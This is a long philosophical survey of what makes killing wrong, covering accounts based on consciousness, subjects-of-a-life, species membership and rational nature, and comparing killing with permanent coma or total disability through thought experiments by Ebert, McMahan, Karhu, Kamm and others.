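1. What makes you a somebody rather than a something is your capacity for phenomenal consciousness.
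2. You have this capacity essentially, meaning that you could not lose it and still exist.
3. The capacity is all-or-nothing.
4. Our equal worth must rest on a property that we have for as long as we exist, that does not come in degrees, and that marks an important difference in nature. The capacity for phenomenal consciousness fits this description, and the alternatives do not.
5. So every being with the capacity has equal worth, and killing any one of them is as wrong as killing any other, other things being equal.

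Ebert supports the first premise by pointing out that a computer might make information available to all of its systems, and so have access consciousness, while remaining a mere thing. He requires only the capacity for experience, not current experience, because we say that "somebody" is asleep, never that "something" is.

Ebert supports the second premise with F. Scott Fitzgerald's story about Benjamin Button, who is born old and grows younger. By the end Benjamin is a baby who notices little more than light, dark and the smell of milk, and then everything goes dark. Ebert finds it impossible to believe that Benjamin could survive after that as a cluster of cells. The psychological account of identity seems to imply that Benjamin was already gone while he could still smell the milk, and Ebert finds this just as hard to believe.

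Ebert wants a theory on which you exist only as long as you keep the capacity for consciousness. McMahan's embodied mind account has this result, and so does a theory by the philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne, so Ebert does not have to choose between them. Dainton and Bayne imagine a device that diverts your stream of consciousness into another brain without interruption, and they think you would go with the stream, whereas McMahan would say that you stay with your brain.

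In the third premise, Ebert means that there is either some experience, however simple, or none, like a light that is on or off. This is compatible with some minds being richer than others. Bats can find their way by echolocation and we cannot, so their experience is richer than ours in that respect.

Even if consciousness is all-or-nothing, a being's worth might still depend on how rich its experience is, as Shepherd thinks. Ebert's complaint that McMahan draws an arbitrary line does not count against Shepherd, because worth could rise gradually on Shepherd's account. Ebert's real reason for equality is the conviction that no human being is worth less than another. That is a good reason, but it concerns human beings, and he needs further argument to extend it to every creature that has any experience.

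The second premise does not show that the capacity matters morally. Many philosophers think Clara could not have had different parents. If they are right, having those parents is essential to her too, but it does not give her any worth.

Ebert himself raises a worry about the third premise. He imagines a man, Oran, whose injured brain, like that of Stratton-Lake's John, cannot support consciousness unless doctors rebuild it. Ebert leans towards saying that Oran has ceased to exist and that his body no longer has full worth, although it might still be wrong to destroy it. He knows that many people will think Oran keeps his worth throughout. Ebert could agree with them by saying that any repairable brain has the capacity for consciousness, but repairs can be more or less extensive, so the capacity might then come in degrees after all.

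### Regan's subjects of a life

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the American philosopher Tom Regan argued that all *subjects-of-a-life*, including many animals, have equal inherent value, which gives them a right to respectful treatment and so a right not to be killed. In the definition Ebert quotes from Regan, subjects-of-a-life have beliefs, desires, perception, memory and a sense of their own future. They feel pleasure and pain, act to get what they want, remain the same individual over time, and can fare well or badly regardless of their use to anyone else.

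Ebert objects that most of these abilities develop gradually, so Regan has the same problem as McMahan in deciding where to draw the line. Regan said only that mentally normal mammals aged a year or more are above it. This leaves newborns in doubt, since they have at most a vague sense of the future. Ebert adds that on Regan's view our worth depends on abilities that we once lacked and may lose.

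However, Regan's longer list has the advantage of excluding Lee's creature, whose only experience is of slight brightness. The creature has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, so on Ebert's account it has the same worth as Clara, and killing it would be as wrong as killing her, other things being equal. That is very hard to believe, because the creature has no desires or feelings, and nothing can go well or badly for it.

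### Zombies and Vulcans

Philosophers use imaginary beings to test whether consciousness is necessary for moral status. A *zombie* behaves exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. A *Vulcan*, an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. Vulcans still have serious goals, such as advancing science and helping the people around them.

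Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous. DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious without feeling anything, and who do what is right because it is right. He thinks they lack moral status because they do not care emotionally whether they achieve their aims and so have nothing at stake. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, finds both judgments somewhat compelling.

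If only good feelings give a life value, as Shepherd argued earlier, the Vulcan's death is no great loss. On the activity reading of his account, Marquis could explain why killing a Vulcan is wrong, because the Vulcan loses real discoveries and relationships. Ebert's account fully protects Vulcans but gives zombies none of the worth of a conscious subject.

Shepherd argues that anyone who wants to protect Vulcans will find it difficult to exclude zombies:

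1. Experience without feeling does not seem to be enough for moral status. Lee's creature suggests this, and so does a piece of brain tissue in a laboratory that has vivid visual experiences but no goals.
2. So the Vulcan must matter because of something more, such as its goals or its knowledge of what is valuable.
3. A zombie can have goals too, and can know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble.
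4. So zombies seem to have moral status as well, unless there is a reason why goals or knowledge count only in a conscious being.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers such a reason, that a Vulcan consciously registers whether its goals succeed or fail. Shepherd replies that a zombie registers this too, and asks why the registering has to be conscious. He finds it more promising to say that experience puts us in direct contact with valuable things, but he doubts that this contact is special enough to exclude zombies. One could also say that goals matter only in combination with consciousness. Shepherd thinks this looks ad hoc, though ethics contains other conditions that work only together. For example, neither consent nor information is enough for permission without the other. Ebert can explain why the combination matters, since without consciousness there is nobody for whom the goals could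 be good. Shepherd answers that a zombie would be somebody, because it would have values, a personality and ambitions.

Both sides are left arguing mostly from cases. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist about to cut open a small robot while its mother, another robot, begs him to stop. Kagan stipulates that the robots feel nothing, but he has no doubt that cutting the robot open would be wrong. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel replies that only someone seriously confused could think that rearranging metal plates harms anyone, and that we are moved by words like "desperately" in the story. Shepherd concludes that it is reasonable to require feeling, to require only consciousness, or to require neither.

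These cases test whether a being must be conscious for killing it to be wrong. Even if killing a zombie would be wrong, consciousness might still be enough to make killing a newborn wrong.

### Levy's case for functional capacities

Levy argues that consciousness may be enough to give a being some moral value, but that most of a being's moral value comes from other mental capacities, which are functional. We can define functional capacities by what they do, such as making information available for reasoning and planning.

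One argument on the other side comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert, which Kriegel adapts. God offers to fulfil all your desires if you give up phenomenal consciousness permanently. You might write a great work of philosophy, but you would feel nothing. Kriegel says that, as far as his own good is concerned, he would be just as happy for God to destroy him and replace him with a duplicate. Levy doubts that everyone would agree, because the Greeks of Homer's time prized glory so highly that they might have accepted the offer for their own sakes. He mentions the obvious counterexample, the dead Achilles in the *Odyssey*, who would rather be a poor man's labourer than king of the dead.

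Kriegel also argues that consciousness gives us dignity because nobody else can have our experiences. Levy replies that a silent thought about giraffes is just as private, whether or not there is anything it is like to have it. He also thinks that having a point of view doesn't require consciousness, only that a mind bring together information from its different systems. If he is right, we will probably have good reason to treat some AI systems as moral beings long before anyone finds out whether they are conscious.

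Levy's replies show that privacy is a poor explanation of why consciousness matters, but not that a being without experience has anything to lose. His view also has trouble with newborns, the case that made consciousness an attractive explanation in the first place. A newborn does not reason or plan, so if those capacities explain most of the wrongness of killing, killing a newborn is again much less wrong than killing an adult.

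### Squirrels and newborns

Ebert accepts that killing a squirrel is as seriously wrong as killing you or me, so a benefit to others that is too small to justify killing one of us is also too small to justify killing a squirrel. After reviewing the scientific evidence, he considers it certain or almost certain that mammals, parrots and crows are conscious, and very likely that other birds are. He thinks fish, reptiles, amphibians, crabs and octopuses are likely to be conscious, and insects and spiders unlikely to be.

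Giving up meat would not be enough to comply. Ebert cites an estimate that growing crops in the United States kills about 15 field animals per hectare each year, though other researchers dispute the figure. At that rate, a 100-hectare farm would kill 1,500 animals a year, and nobody would tolerate a farm that killed 1,500 people. Ebert hopes that cheap measures, such as loudspeakers on tractors to scare animals away, could reduce the deaths to the level we accept among builders and lorry drivers.

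Levy treats the same implication as a reason to reject such views. If we owed mice the respect we owe people, it would be wrong to set traps around a grain store, even if only a few mice would die and many people depended on the grain.

Shepherd replied to a similar worry that other reasons can outweigh the reason against killing he describes, so it may often be permissible to kill animals. But that reason applies equally to a mouse and a newborn. If it makes killing a newborn very hard to justify, it does the same for killing a mouse, and if protecting grain is enough to outweigh it, it gives a newborn equally little protection. Shepherd accepts that we have the same reason to respect some animals as we have to respect infants, and thinks this may be a strength of the proposal. We could protect newborns more strongly by adding Marquis's account, since a newborn has a much more valuable future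 than a mouse, but then that future would explain most of the difference between killing a newborn and killing a mouse.

### One minute left, and a life of pain

If only the victim's worth matters, killing someone who has one minute to live is as wrong as killing someone with 50 years ahead. This fits the case of the mother whom a Nazi officer shoots on the way to the gas chamber. It fits less well when killing a person with a minute to live would save somebody else.

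If killing is bad because it removes something valuable from the world, it should matter how long that thing would have lasted, as it does with art. A vandal who slashes a painting a minute before a fire would have destroyed it shows contempt for the painting, but he does far less damage than if it would otherwise have survived for centuries. Someone who thinks it makes no difference how long the victim would have lived must think the wrong lies in the killer's disrespect, which again leaves the problem of why killing is so much worse than tweaking someone's nose.

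It is also unclear why respect for a subject should ever permit ending a life of pure suffering. When a patient asks to die, we can say that respecting her means respecting her choice, but a dog can't make that request. Suppose a dog has a disease that will keep it in agony until it dies. Most people think it kind for a vet to kill the dog painlessly. But if the dog has the same worth as Clara, and killing it fails to respect that worth, the vet seems to do it a serious wrong.

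A defender could say that respecting a subject means trying to see the world from its point of view, which Ebert mentions is how Bernard Williams understood respect for persons. Anyone who looks at the dog's life from its point of view will see only pain ahead, and can kill the dog for its own sake. This sensible idea of respect can also condemn killing a healthy dog. But it makes the respectfulness of a killing depend on whether the experiences ahead are good or bad. A dog or a newborn with only a minute left has hardly any experiences ahead, so it is again unclear why killing it would be a grave wrong.

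## Being human as the ground of the wrong

On Ebert's account, a squirrel has as strong a claim not to be killed as a newborn. Most people think the newborn's claim is much stronger, and many would say this is because the newborn is human. A similar idea has become more common in law. Ebert reports that only five national constitutions appealed to human dignity before 1945, compared with 162 in 2012.

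The victim's humanity might explain the wrong of killing in at least three ways. Many religious thinkers hold that human life is sacred. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, argue that every human being belongs to a rational kind from the start and has full worth for that reason. Kumar (2008), in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, argues that human beings owe one another respect as members of one species, without claiming that they rank above other animals.

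### Sacred life and its exceptions

Many people who use the phrase "sanctity of life" allow some intentional killing. Tollefsen, who allows none, notes that many Catholic defenders of the sanctity of life accept capital punishment. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas seems to have thought that a murderer turns against reason and loses the dignity of a human being. The theologian Meilaender contrasts this with Pope John Paul II's statement in 1995 that "Not even a murderer loses his personal dignity". In 2024 the Vatican's doctrinal office declared that human beings have "infinite dignity", which Tollefsen finds hard to reconcile with allowing any of them to be killed intentionally.

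Tollefsen also points out that great worth alone does not rule out killing, because someone might destroy one thing of great worth to save two. He therefore relies mainly on his argument that nobody can rank basic goods against each other.

Calling human life sacred also does not explain why a squirrel's life is not sacred. The traditional answer is that God made human beings in his image and gave souls only to them. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, asks how we could tell that animals lack souls, when souls first appeared during evolution, and what happens to an embryo's soul if the embryo splits into twins. Anyone who cannot accept the religious answer has to find another difference between human beings and squirrels.

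### The argument from species overlap

The obvious difference is that human beings can reason, plan, speak and act on moral principles. The trouble is that some human beings can't. Bentham remarked that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old infant. Philosophers have developed this into the argument from species overlap, also known as the argument from marginal cases:

1. If every human being has a stronger claim not to be killed than any animal, all human beings must share some morally important feature that animals lack.
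2. If a mental ability is demanding enough to exclude all animals, some human beings lack it too.
3. If a mental ability is simple enough for all human beings to have it, some animals have it too.
4. So no mental ability gives every human being a stronger claim than any animal.

Infants will usually develop the abilities they lack, so the harder cases are people who never will. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan considers human beings whose mental capacities and potential have from birth been no higher than a chimpanzee's. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that we can be certain this is true of anyone. McMahan replies that some infants lack the capacity for consciousness altogether, and that it would be surprising if no human brain ever developed to a level between theirs and that of a person.

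We could accept the argument either by protecting animals much better or by concluding that killing some human beings is less wrong than we thought. According to *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosophers who introduced such cases wanted to improve the treatment of animals and took for granted that severely impaired people should be protected. Someone who rejects both options has to find a feature that every human being has, even those who cannot reason.

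### What I essentially am

Lee and George think that this feature is a *rational nature*, the natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice. In their view we all have this capacity, even if it takes years to develop or a disability prevents us from ever using it. They regard each of us as a *substance*, an individual thing that remains the same thing while its features change. Slightly simplified, the argument that Ebert quotes from their work is:

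1. You and I have the kind of worth that gives us rights.
2. We have this worth because of what we essentially are, not because of features that we could gain or lose.
3. What we essentially are is human organisms.
4. Human organisms come into existence at conception.
5. So a being with that worth comes into existence at conception.

Ebert grants premise 1 and rejects premise 3, the animalist view that I am the same individual as the embryo I came from. Premise 4 needs a small correction. For about 14 days after conception, an embryo can split into identical twins. The twins cannot both be the original embryo, and there is no reason to identify one of them with it rather than the other, so some human organisms begin later than conception. Lee and George could say that no human organism exists until twinning is impossible, which Ebert thinks would weaken the argument only slightly. They could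 also say that the original embryo ceases to exist when it splits, but then every natural twinning would involve a death.

The main dispute is about premise 2. Ebert has some sympathy with it, since he also thinks our worth depends on what we essentially are. But the premise leaves open which feature of a human organism gives it worth. Lee and George agree that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* is not itself what gives us worth. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that a rational nature is enough for full worth, even in someone who will never be able to reason.

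They offer several reasons for basing worth on a thing's nature. One is that if a child mattered only as a bearer of valuable features, it would not be wrong to kill one child in order to have two more. Ebert answers that valuing something for its features differs from valuing the features themselves. Someone can value a bicycle for its comfort without valuing comfort in general. McMahan can likewise say that mental abilities give a person worth while denying that anyone with the same abilities could replace her.

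Lee and George also think their view avoids McMahan's difficulty in explaining equal worth, because mental abilities come in degrees and having a nature does not. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, adds that an adult's ability to reason is just a more developed form of a *radical capacity* that the embryo already has. A student who could run a marathon after eight or ten weeks of training has this kind of capacity to run one. Lee thinks it is arbitrary to protect only those whose capacity has reached a certain stage. But the student already has legs, lungs and a heart to strengthen, whereas an early embryo has no brain. Ebert reasonably denies that the embryo's capacity differs from the adult's only in degree.

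Lee imagines that he is in a coma and will certainly wake up, but without any of his memories or skills, and will have to learn to walk and talk again. Killing him would still be wrong, and his past consciousness cannot be the reason because he has lost everything he gained from it. Lee says the killer would deprive him of his "whole future as a rational being". Marquis would give almost exactly the same explanation, which does not apply to anyone who will never reason. The example therefore supports the view that a future matters, but not the view that a capacity matters even if it can never be used.

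Finally, Lee and George appeal to fairness. They argue that because I expect other rational agents to respect what I pursue, I must respect what they pursue, and that these agents include those who are rational only "potentially". The argument is persuasive about people who can make the same demand of me, but it does not by itself cover those who never could. Ewin's argument, which bases the wrong of murder on a bargain among people who restrain themselves, has the same limitation.

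### Cells, aliens and infants who will never think

Marquis's example of a culture of human cancer cells is not a problem for the substance view, because Lee and George say that a person must be a whole individual, not a part of one. An embryo qualifies because it directs its own growth towards maturity.

On this view, killing intelligent aliens would also be wrong, because their rational nature would give them the same worth as us. Tollefsen says such aliens would be "human beings" in the sense his argument requires, because we could share goods such as knowledge, play and friendship with them. Strictly speaking, then, these views ground the wrong in something that being biologically human guarantees, not in being biologically human itself.

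Infants with anencephaly put this guarantee in doubt. They are born without a cerebrum, nearly all die soon after birth, and none will ever reason. Lee and George have to say that these infants still have a natural capacity for reason, and Ebert asks what that could mean.

If the capacity is the potential to develop the ability to reason in normal circumstances, these infants lack it. Ebert adds that healthy adults lack this potential too, because they can already reason. Similarly, it would have been odd for Barack Obama to say, while president, that he had the potential to become president. Lee can answer the point about adults, since he thinks their ability is the developed form of the same capacity, but this does not show that the infants have it.

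If the infant has the capacity to reason because some future treatment, such as a partial brain transplant, could enable it to do so, then a lion might have that capacity too. It seems that surgeons could, in principle, one day give a lion extra brain tissue. Adults profoundly impaired since birth raise the same problem.

Lee and George hold that adults who have lost the ability to reason because of dementia or injury remain the same kind of being for as long as they live. McMahan finds it more plausible that someone can keep a moral status after losing the abilities that first gave it to her, just as people may be able to wrong the dead. McMahan's view explains why we might owe respect to a woman with advanced dementia, but not why we owe it to someone who never had those abilities.

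### Genes and ancestors

The philosopher Matthew Liao argues that all human beings have rights because they have the genetic basis for moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons. A person can have this basis without the ability, just as a man who loses both hands in an accident still has the genes for growing hands. Infants with anencephaly may qualify, since a lack of vitamin B9 in the mother's diet seems to contribute to the condition, and in such cases the infant's genes may be sound.

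McMahan replies that scientists could presumably create a human embryo without some of the genes needed for normal brain growth. It would still be human but would lack the genetic basis for reason. He also imagines two people with severe impairments, one because something blocked the action of normal genes and the other because of faulty genes. On a genetic view, the first would be our equal and the second might not be, even if the second had greater mental abilities.

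Ebert's main objection concerns evolution. Your ancestors form a line leading back to a small mammal that climbed trees and ate insects, and each animal in the line is almost exactly like its neighbours. If the genetic basis for moral agency gives full worth, some ancestor, whom Ebert calls Eve, was the first to have those genes. Killing Eve would have been as wrong as killing you, but killing her parents would have been much less wrong. Yet we probably could not have told which of the three had the genes, and her parents might have reasoned better than she did if they had grown up in better conditions.

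Lee and George could reply that the difference between Eve and her parents was not small. They think that animals can perceive that two triangular shapes are similar, but only human beings grasp what makes something a triangle. If this is a difference in kind, Eve was the first with a nature that made conceptual thought possible. Ebert needs a similar answer, because one of his ancestors must have been the first to have any experience. Still, it is easier to believe that experience is either present or absent than that conceptual thought is, because children seem to acquire conceptual thought gradually. Even if Lee and George are right about Eve, it does not follow that an infant with anencephaly has the capacity for conceptual thought.

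### The nature of the kind

Other philosophers accept that some human beings have no capacity for reason in any useful sense, and base their worth on the kind they belong to. Carl Cohen wrote that people whose disabilities prevent them from acting morally remain members of the moral community because "The issue is one of kind." On this view, every member of a kind whose normal members can reason has full worth.

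McMahan objects that a feature is not part of your nature just because it is typical of your kind. He imagines that the Christian doctrine of original sin is true, so that everyone is born sinful and deserves hell unless Jesus saves them. God then creates one woman without original sin, in a society that has never heard of Jesus. It would be unjust to send her to hell on the grounds that sinfulness is normal for human beings. If we should not hold a typical human fault against someone who lacks it, we need a reason to credit people with typical human abilities they lack.

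Ebert asks why the relevant kind should be the species, since humans and dogs are both also mammals. If worth depended on whether mammals normally reason, either dogs would have full worth or humans would lack it.

He adds that this account makes a person's worth depend on what others are like. A severely impaired man has full worth if most human beings can reason, but he would have none in a world where no human being ever could, although nothing about him would be different. McMahan's example of the "Superchimp" raises the opposite problem. Gene therapy gives a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, but she belongs to a kind whose members normally lack such a mind, so on this account her new abilities would not improve her status.

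### Kumar's reply to McMahan

Kumar agrees that a statistical norm cannot determine how we should treat anyone. Many of the seeds he sows in his vegetable garden never germinate, but it is still a seed's nature to grow into a plant. Similarly, he thinks that learning to govern one's own life by reason belongs to the characteristic human life cycle, however many people do so. This lets him answer Ebert's question about mammals, since a species has a characteristic life cycle in a way that mammals in general do not.

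Kumar replies to the Superchimp example by saying that she may belong to a new species, and that we could not settle this without observing a population of such animals. But if she can talk to us and fear for her future, it seems wrong to wait for a biological classification before recognizing her claim on us.

Kumar compares respect for human life with respect for Leonardo's *The Last Supper*. Nobody has to travel to admire the painting, but everyone has a reason not to attack it with spray paint. What we must do to respect a living thing depends on the characteristic life of its species. That explains why we should give gene therapy to a human fetus with a brain defect but need not give a dog a similar treatment to enable it to reason. McMahan's account implies that, for the sake of the individual treated, we have no more reason to treat the fetus than the dog, and he admits that this is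 deeply counterintuitive. When no treatment can help severely impaired people, Kumar thinks respect requires us to help them enjoy whatever human goods they can.

Kumar's explanation of why killing them is wrong is less convincing. The usual reason for respecting persons is that their lives are theirs to direct, but some human beings will never direct their own lives. He answers that the importance of self-government justifies a general set of principles for how human beings treat one another, and that these principles cover everyone born of human parents. This resembles Hooker's defence of rules and faces a similar objection, that the ultimate reason not to kill an impaired woman would be the value of an ability that other people have.

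Ebert thinks Kumar's appeal to a normal life cycle faces a dilemma. If the life cycle reveals a capacity that every human being really has, Kumar returns to the substance view and its problem with anencephaly. If it does not, some human beings have full protection only because of their connection with others.

Perhaps that connection matters in itself, as a family tie does. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon says that being "of human born" is a strong reason for us to give someone the same status as other human beings. McMahan replies that such a tie would give only human beings a reason. Visiting Martians could then permissibly treat severely impaired people as we treat animals, though they might have to spare these people for our sake, as they might spare our pets. He also doubts that species is the right kind of tie, since it is purely biological, like race, rather than personal, like the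 relation between parent and child. The comparison with race is harsh, because partiality to human beings can protect very vulnerable people, though McMahan thinks the harm it does to animals outweighs this protection.

Species membership may be easier to defend as a basis for legal rights. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) proposes giving animals legal rights according to their species instead of their individual capacities, partly because theories that base rights on sentience leave some human beings unprotected. If the law protects everyone born of human parents, courts don't have to test a disabled person's mental abilities before deciding whether she has a right to life. That is a good reason for a legal rule that covers all human beings, even if it does not explain why killing each of them is wrong.

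## Ending life, ending consciousness and ending abilities

Killing Clara at 40 ends her life, ends her consciousness and takes away all her abilities. Anyone who thinks killing is wrong because the victim is a living human being must think the loss of life matters in itself. These three losses nearly always occur together, so ordinary murders cannot show which of them explains why killing is wrong. To separate them, philosophers compare killing with other things an attacker might do to her, some of which are impossible in real life.

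| What the attacker does | Is Clara alive? | Is she conscious? | Can she do things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills her | No | No | No |
| Puts her in a coma until she dies | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves her with experiences but no control over anything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turns her into a zombie | Yes | No | Yes |

### Death or a coma that never ends

*Nothing to lose?*, a post on Practical Ethics, describes a case in which John shoots his brother Jack in the head for an inheritance. Jack survives for ten years but is never aware of anything again. It is hard to see how dying at once would have been worse for Jack, and the post suggests that the ten years may be worse.

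Courts usually punish killing more severely than disabling. Driver, in *On 'What makes killing wrong?'*, points out that in many places the law does not count someone as a murder victim if he lingers in such a state for more than a year. She sees a reason to treat attacks like John's as a form of murder. Frances Kamm draws the opposite lesson. She thinks people would not treat someone who causes a permanent coma as harshly as a killer, and that killing is wrong partly because one person determines another's nonexistence against his will. But the leniency may have more practical reasons, since doctors can be wrong about whether a coma is permanent, and the cause of a death gets harder to prove as the years pass.

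### Lippert-Rasmussen's trilemma

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2007 that three attractive claims cannot all be true. As Karhu sets them out, they are, slightly simplified:

1. All killings of persons are equally wrong.
2. It is more wrong to make someone unconscious for a longer time than for a shorter time.
3. Taking a certain amount of conscious life from someone by killing her is exactly as wrong as taking the same amount by making her unconscious.

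Suppose Ed has 50 years left to live and Flo has one. The first claim implies that killing Ed is as wrong as killing Flo. The second implies that putting Ed in a coma until he dies is more wrong than doing the same to Flo. The third implies that putting either of them in such a coma is as wrong as killing that person. Together, the second and third claims imply that killing Ed is more wrong than killing Flo, which contradicts the first. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the first claim, the Equal Wrongness Thesis.

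Karhu also rejects that thesis, but he doesn't think this argument refutes it. Killing might be worse because an unconscious person usually wakes up and a dead one never does. Lippert-Rasmussen can avoid this problem by limiting the third claim to comas that last until death. But the second claim must then cover such comas too, which makes it much less obvious. A year of unconsciousness seemed obviously worse than a day because we were imagining victims who wake up. Someone who thinks that killing Ed is as wrong as killing Flo may well say the same about ending their conscious lives with a drug.

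Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that the third claim follows from the usual theories of killing. If killing is wrong because it harms the victim, for example, a permanent coma seems to do just as much harm. Karhu replies that we cannot yet rely on these theories, because one of the main questions we use to choose between them is whether all killings are equally wrong.

### Karhu's argument

Karhu's own argument has two premises:

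1. Killing someone is as wrong as making her unconscious until her death, if she loses the same amount of conscious life either way.
2. Making someone unconscious until her death is as wrong as making her unconscious for the same length of time in the middle of her life.

Together they imply that killing someone who has a month left to live is as wrong as making someone unconscious for a month in mid-life. If killing someone with a month left were also as wrong as killing someone with 50 good years ahead, then making a person with 50 good years ahead unconscious for a month would be as wrong as killing her. Karhu calls this absurd and rejects the Equal Wrongness Thesis.

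### Whether death adds to the wrong

Karhu defends his first premise by arguing that if killing were worse than causing a coma that lasts until death, it would need some wrong-making feature that causing the coma lacks. He considers whether that feature could be the end of the victim's existence, the end of her biological life, or the permanence and irreversibility of death.

Like Kamm, Matthew Hanser thinks that ending someone's existence makes a difference. He writes that a person who has been knocked unconscious "continues on in an impaired state", whereas a person who has been killed does not continue at all. Karhu first replies with a case in which a person divides. A driver rushing to hospital can either run you over or press a button that splits you into two people, one on each side of the road, so that the car passes between them. You arguably cease to exist either way, but pressing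 the button is much less wrong. One might answer that division preserves what matters in survival. Karhu says this answer makes the wrong depend on how bad the act is for the victim, which the Equal Wrongness Thesis rules out. That seems too quick, because someone could hold that killing is wrong because nothing that matters survives, without adding that it is worse to take more years.

Karhu's examples of real brain injuries are more convincing. A patient in a permanent vegetative state has irreversible damage to the cortex, and on both the psychological and embodied mind accounts of identity, the person no longer exists. Another patient has damage only to the reticular activating system, a brainstem network needed for consciousness. She will never regain consciousness either, but the parts of her brain that store her memories and character are intact, so on these accounts she still exists.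 If ending someone's existence were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to switch off her life support but not the first patient's, which Karhu finds hard to believe.

A critic might say that ending someone's existence adds to the wrong only when it also ends her conscious life. Karhu then compares two attackers. One destroys his victim's cortex and the other destroys his victim's reticular activating system, and neither victim is ever conscious again. Only the first attack ends the victim's existence, yet it is hard to think that it is worse just because it damages a different part of the brain.

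Hanser also writes that killing interferes with a person more fundamentally than knocking him out, because it permanently stops the basic processes that keep him alive. Karhu imagines someone in a temporary coma whom doctors are about to connect to a life-support machine. If an attacker destroys the parts of her brain that support her mental life before the doctors connect her, her heart and lungs stop. If he does so afterwards, the machine keeps them going, but the attack hardly seems less wrong.

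As for permanence, every victim would have died eventually, so a killer only brings a permanent death forward. Karhu imagines an attacker who infects two men today with Virus X, an incurable and debilitating disease. Albert would otherwise have caught it next week. Bernard will still catch Virus Y next week, which has the same symptoms and suppresses Virus X. The attacker has caused a lifelong illness in Albert and only a week's illness in Bernard, but each man is ill for one week longer than he would have been. Karhu thinks the attacker has wronged them equally. Applied to killing, this means that the wrong depends on the conscious life the victim would otherwise have had, not on how long the killer's effect lasts.

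To test irreversibility, Karhu supposes that a drug once existed that could revive the dead, but all of it is gone and nobody remembers how to make it. In another version, one dose remains, but its owner will never use it. In both cases it is in some sense possible to revive the victim, but killing her is no less wrong than if the drug had never existed.

### Calvin and Dylan

Karhu illustrates his second premise with two men who will each live for exactly 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Calvin has lived for 500 months and Dylan for 999. The coming month would be equally good for both. Karhu claims that making Calvin unconscious for a month is as wrong as doing it to Dylan, although Calvin will wake up and Dylan will not.

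He argues for this by comparing two drugs. The fast drug makes a person unconscious for a month, starting immediately. The delayed drug makes a person unconscious for the last month of his life.

1. Someone secretly gives Dylan the fast drug and Calvin the delayed one. Each loses the 1,000th month of his life. The only difference is that Calvin loses it in more than 40 years' time, and Karhu thinks a delay cannot matter in itself.
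2. Someone gives Calvin the delayed drug and his identical twin, Caleb, the fast one. Each has 500 months left and loses one of them. Neither man's conscious life is over yet, so these acts also seem equally wrong.
3. So giving Dylan the fast drug is as wrong as giving it to Caleb, who is exactly like Calvin.

Kamm has a reason to think that Dylan is harmed more. She holds that death is bad in itself, and not just because of the goods it prevents, since it means that "everything is all over for one". Someone who makes Dylan unconscious for his last month inflicts this on him. Karhu replies that if everything being over were a great evil, a short happy life could be bad overall. Yet if a child died after two happy years, most people would be glad for her sake that she had lived at all. He also points out that everyone has to die, and that dying later doesn't make death less bad in itself.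 This seems the stronger reply, because Dylan's conscious life had to end anyway and the drug only made it end a month sooner.

The philosophers Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck resist in another way, proposing that the wrongness of making someone unconscious depends on how much of her *remaining* conscious life she loses. Killing always takes all of it, so all killings are equally wrong on this principle. They support it by imagining two alien species, one that lives for two years and one that lives for 1,000. Making a newborn unconscious for a year seems far worse if it belongs to the short-lived species. Karhu answers by comparing two older aliens, one from each species, who each have a year left. Cohen and Luck's principle treats making them unconscious for that year as equally wrong, although one would lose half of its life and the other a thousandth. He suggests measuring the loss against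 the victim's *whole* conscious life instead.

| Victim | Time lost | Share of remaining conscious life | Share of whole conscious life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, short-lived species | 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| Newborn, long-lived species | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One-year-old, short-lived species | 1 year | 100% | 50% |
| 999-year-old, long-lived species | 1 year | 100% | 0.1% |
| Calvin | 1 month | 0.2% | 0.1% |
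| Dylan | 1 month | 100% | 0.1% |

Karhu's principle gives believable answers about the aliens, but if killing is no different from causing a coma, the principle should apply to murder too. A 25-year-old who would have lived to 80 loses 69% of her life, and an 80-year-old who would have lived to 85 loses 6%. Killing the younger victim would then be nearly 12 times as wrong, which few people believe. Karhu can give up the principle and keep his argument, since he only needs to show that the two killings are not equally wrong.

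A defender of equal wrongness can resist the argument about the drugs by saying that it is worse to end Dylan's conscious life now than to make Calvin's end a month early, 40 years from now. She then has to explain why the delay matters. If she instead says it doesn't, she seems committed to thinking that slipping Calvin the delayed drug is as wrong as shooting him today. She faces the same difficulty with McMahan's slow poison.

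Karhu's premises are hard to accept too, because the argument would work just as well for a period shorter than a month. If they are true, the Nazi officer who shoots a mother 20 minutes before she would have died in a gas chamber acts no more wrongly, other things being equal, than someone who makes a person unconscious for 20 minutes in the middle of her life. The premises are also a problem for the mixed view, on which every killing involves a large fixed wrong of disrespect as well as the loss, because the same fixed wrong would have to be present whenever anybody knocks a person out for a while.

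Anyone who is sure that the officer commits a terrible murder should therefore reject one of the premises, preferably the second. Karhu's examples make it very plausible that a permanent coma is as bad as death, but they are compatible with the view that ending a person's conscious life is a special wrong, whether the attacker kills her or leaves her unconscious until she dies.

### Conscious but in control of nothing

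If a permanent coma is as bad as death, perhaps killing is wrong because it ends consciousness. In *What makes killing wrong?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller argue instead that killing is wrong because it takes away the victim's abilities. In their example, Abe robs Betty and shoots her in the head so that she cannot testify against him. Abe kills her, but he also causes *total disability*, meaning that she can never again do anything, even think or feel. Anaesthesia also takes away all of a patient's abilities, but only temporarily.

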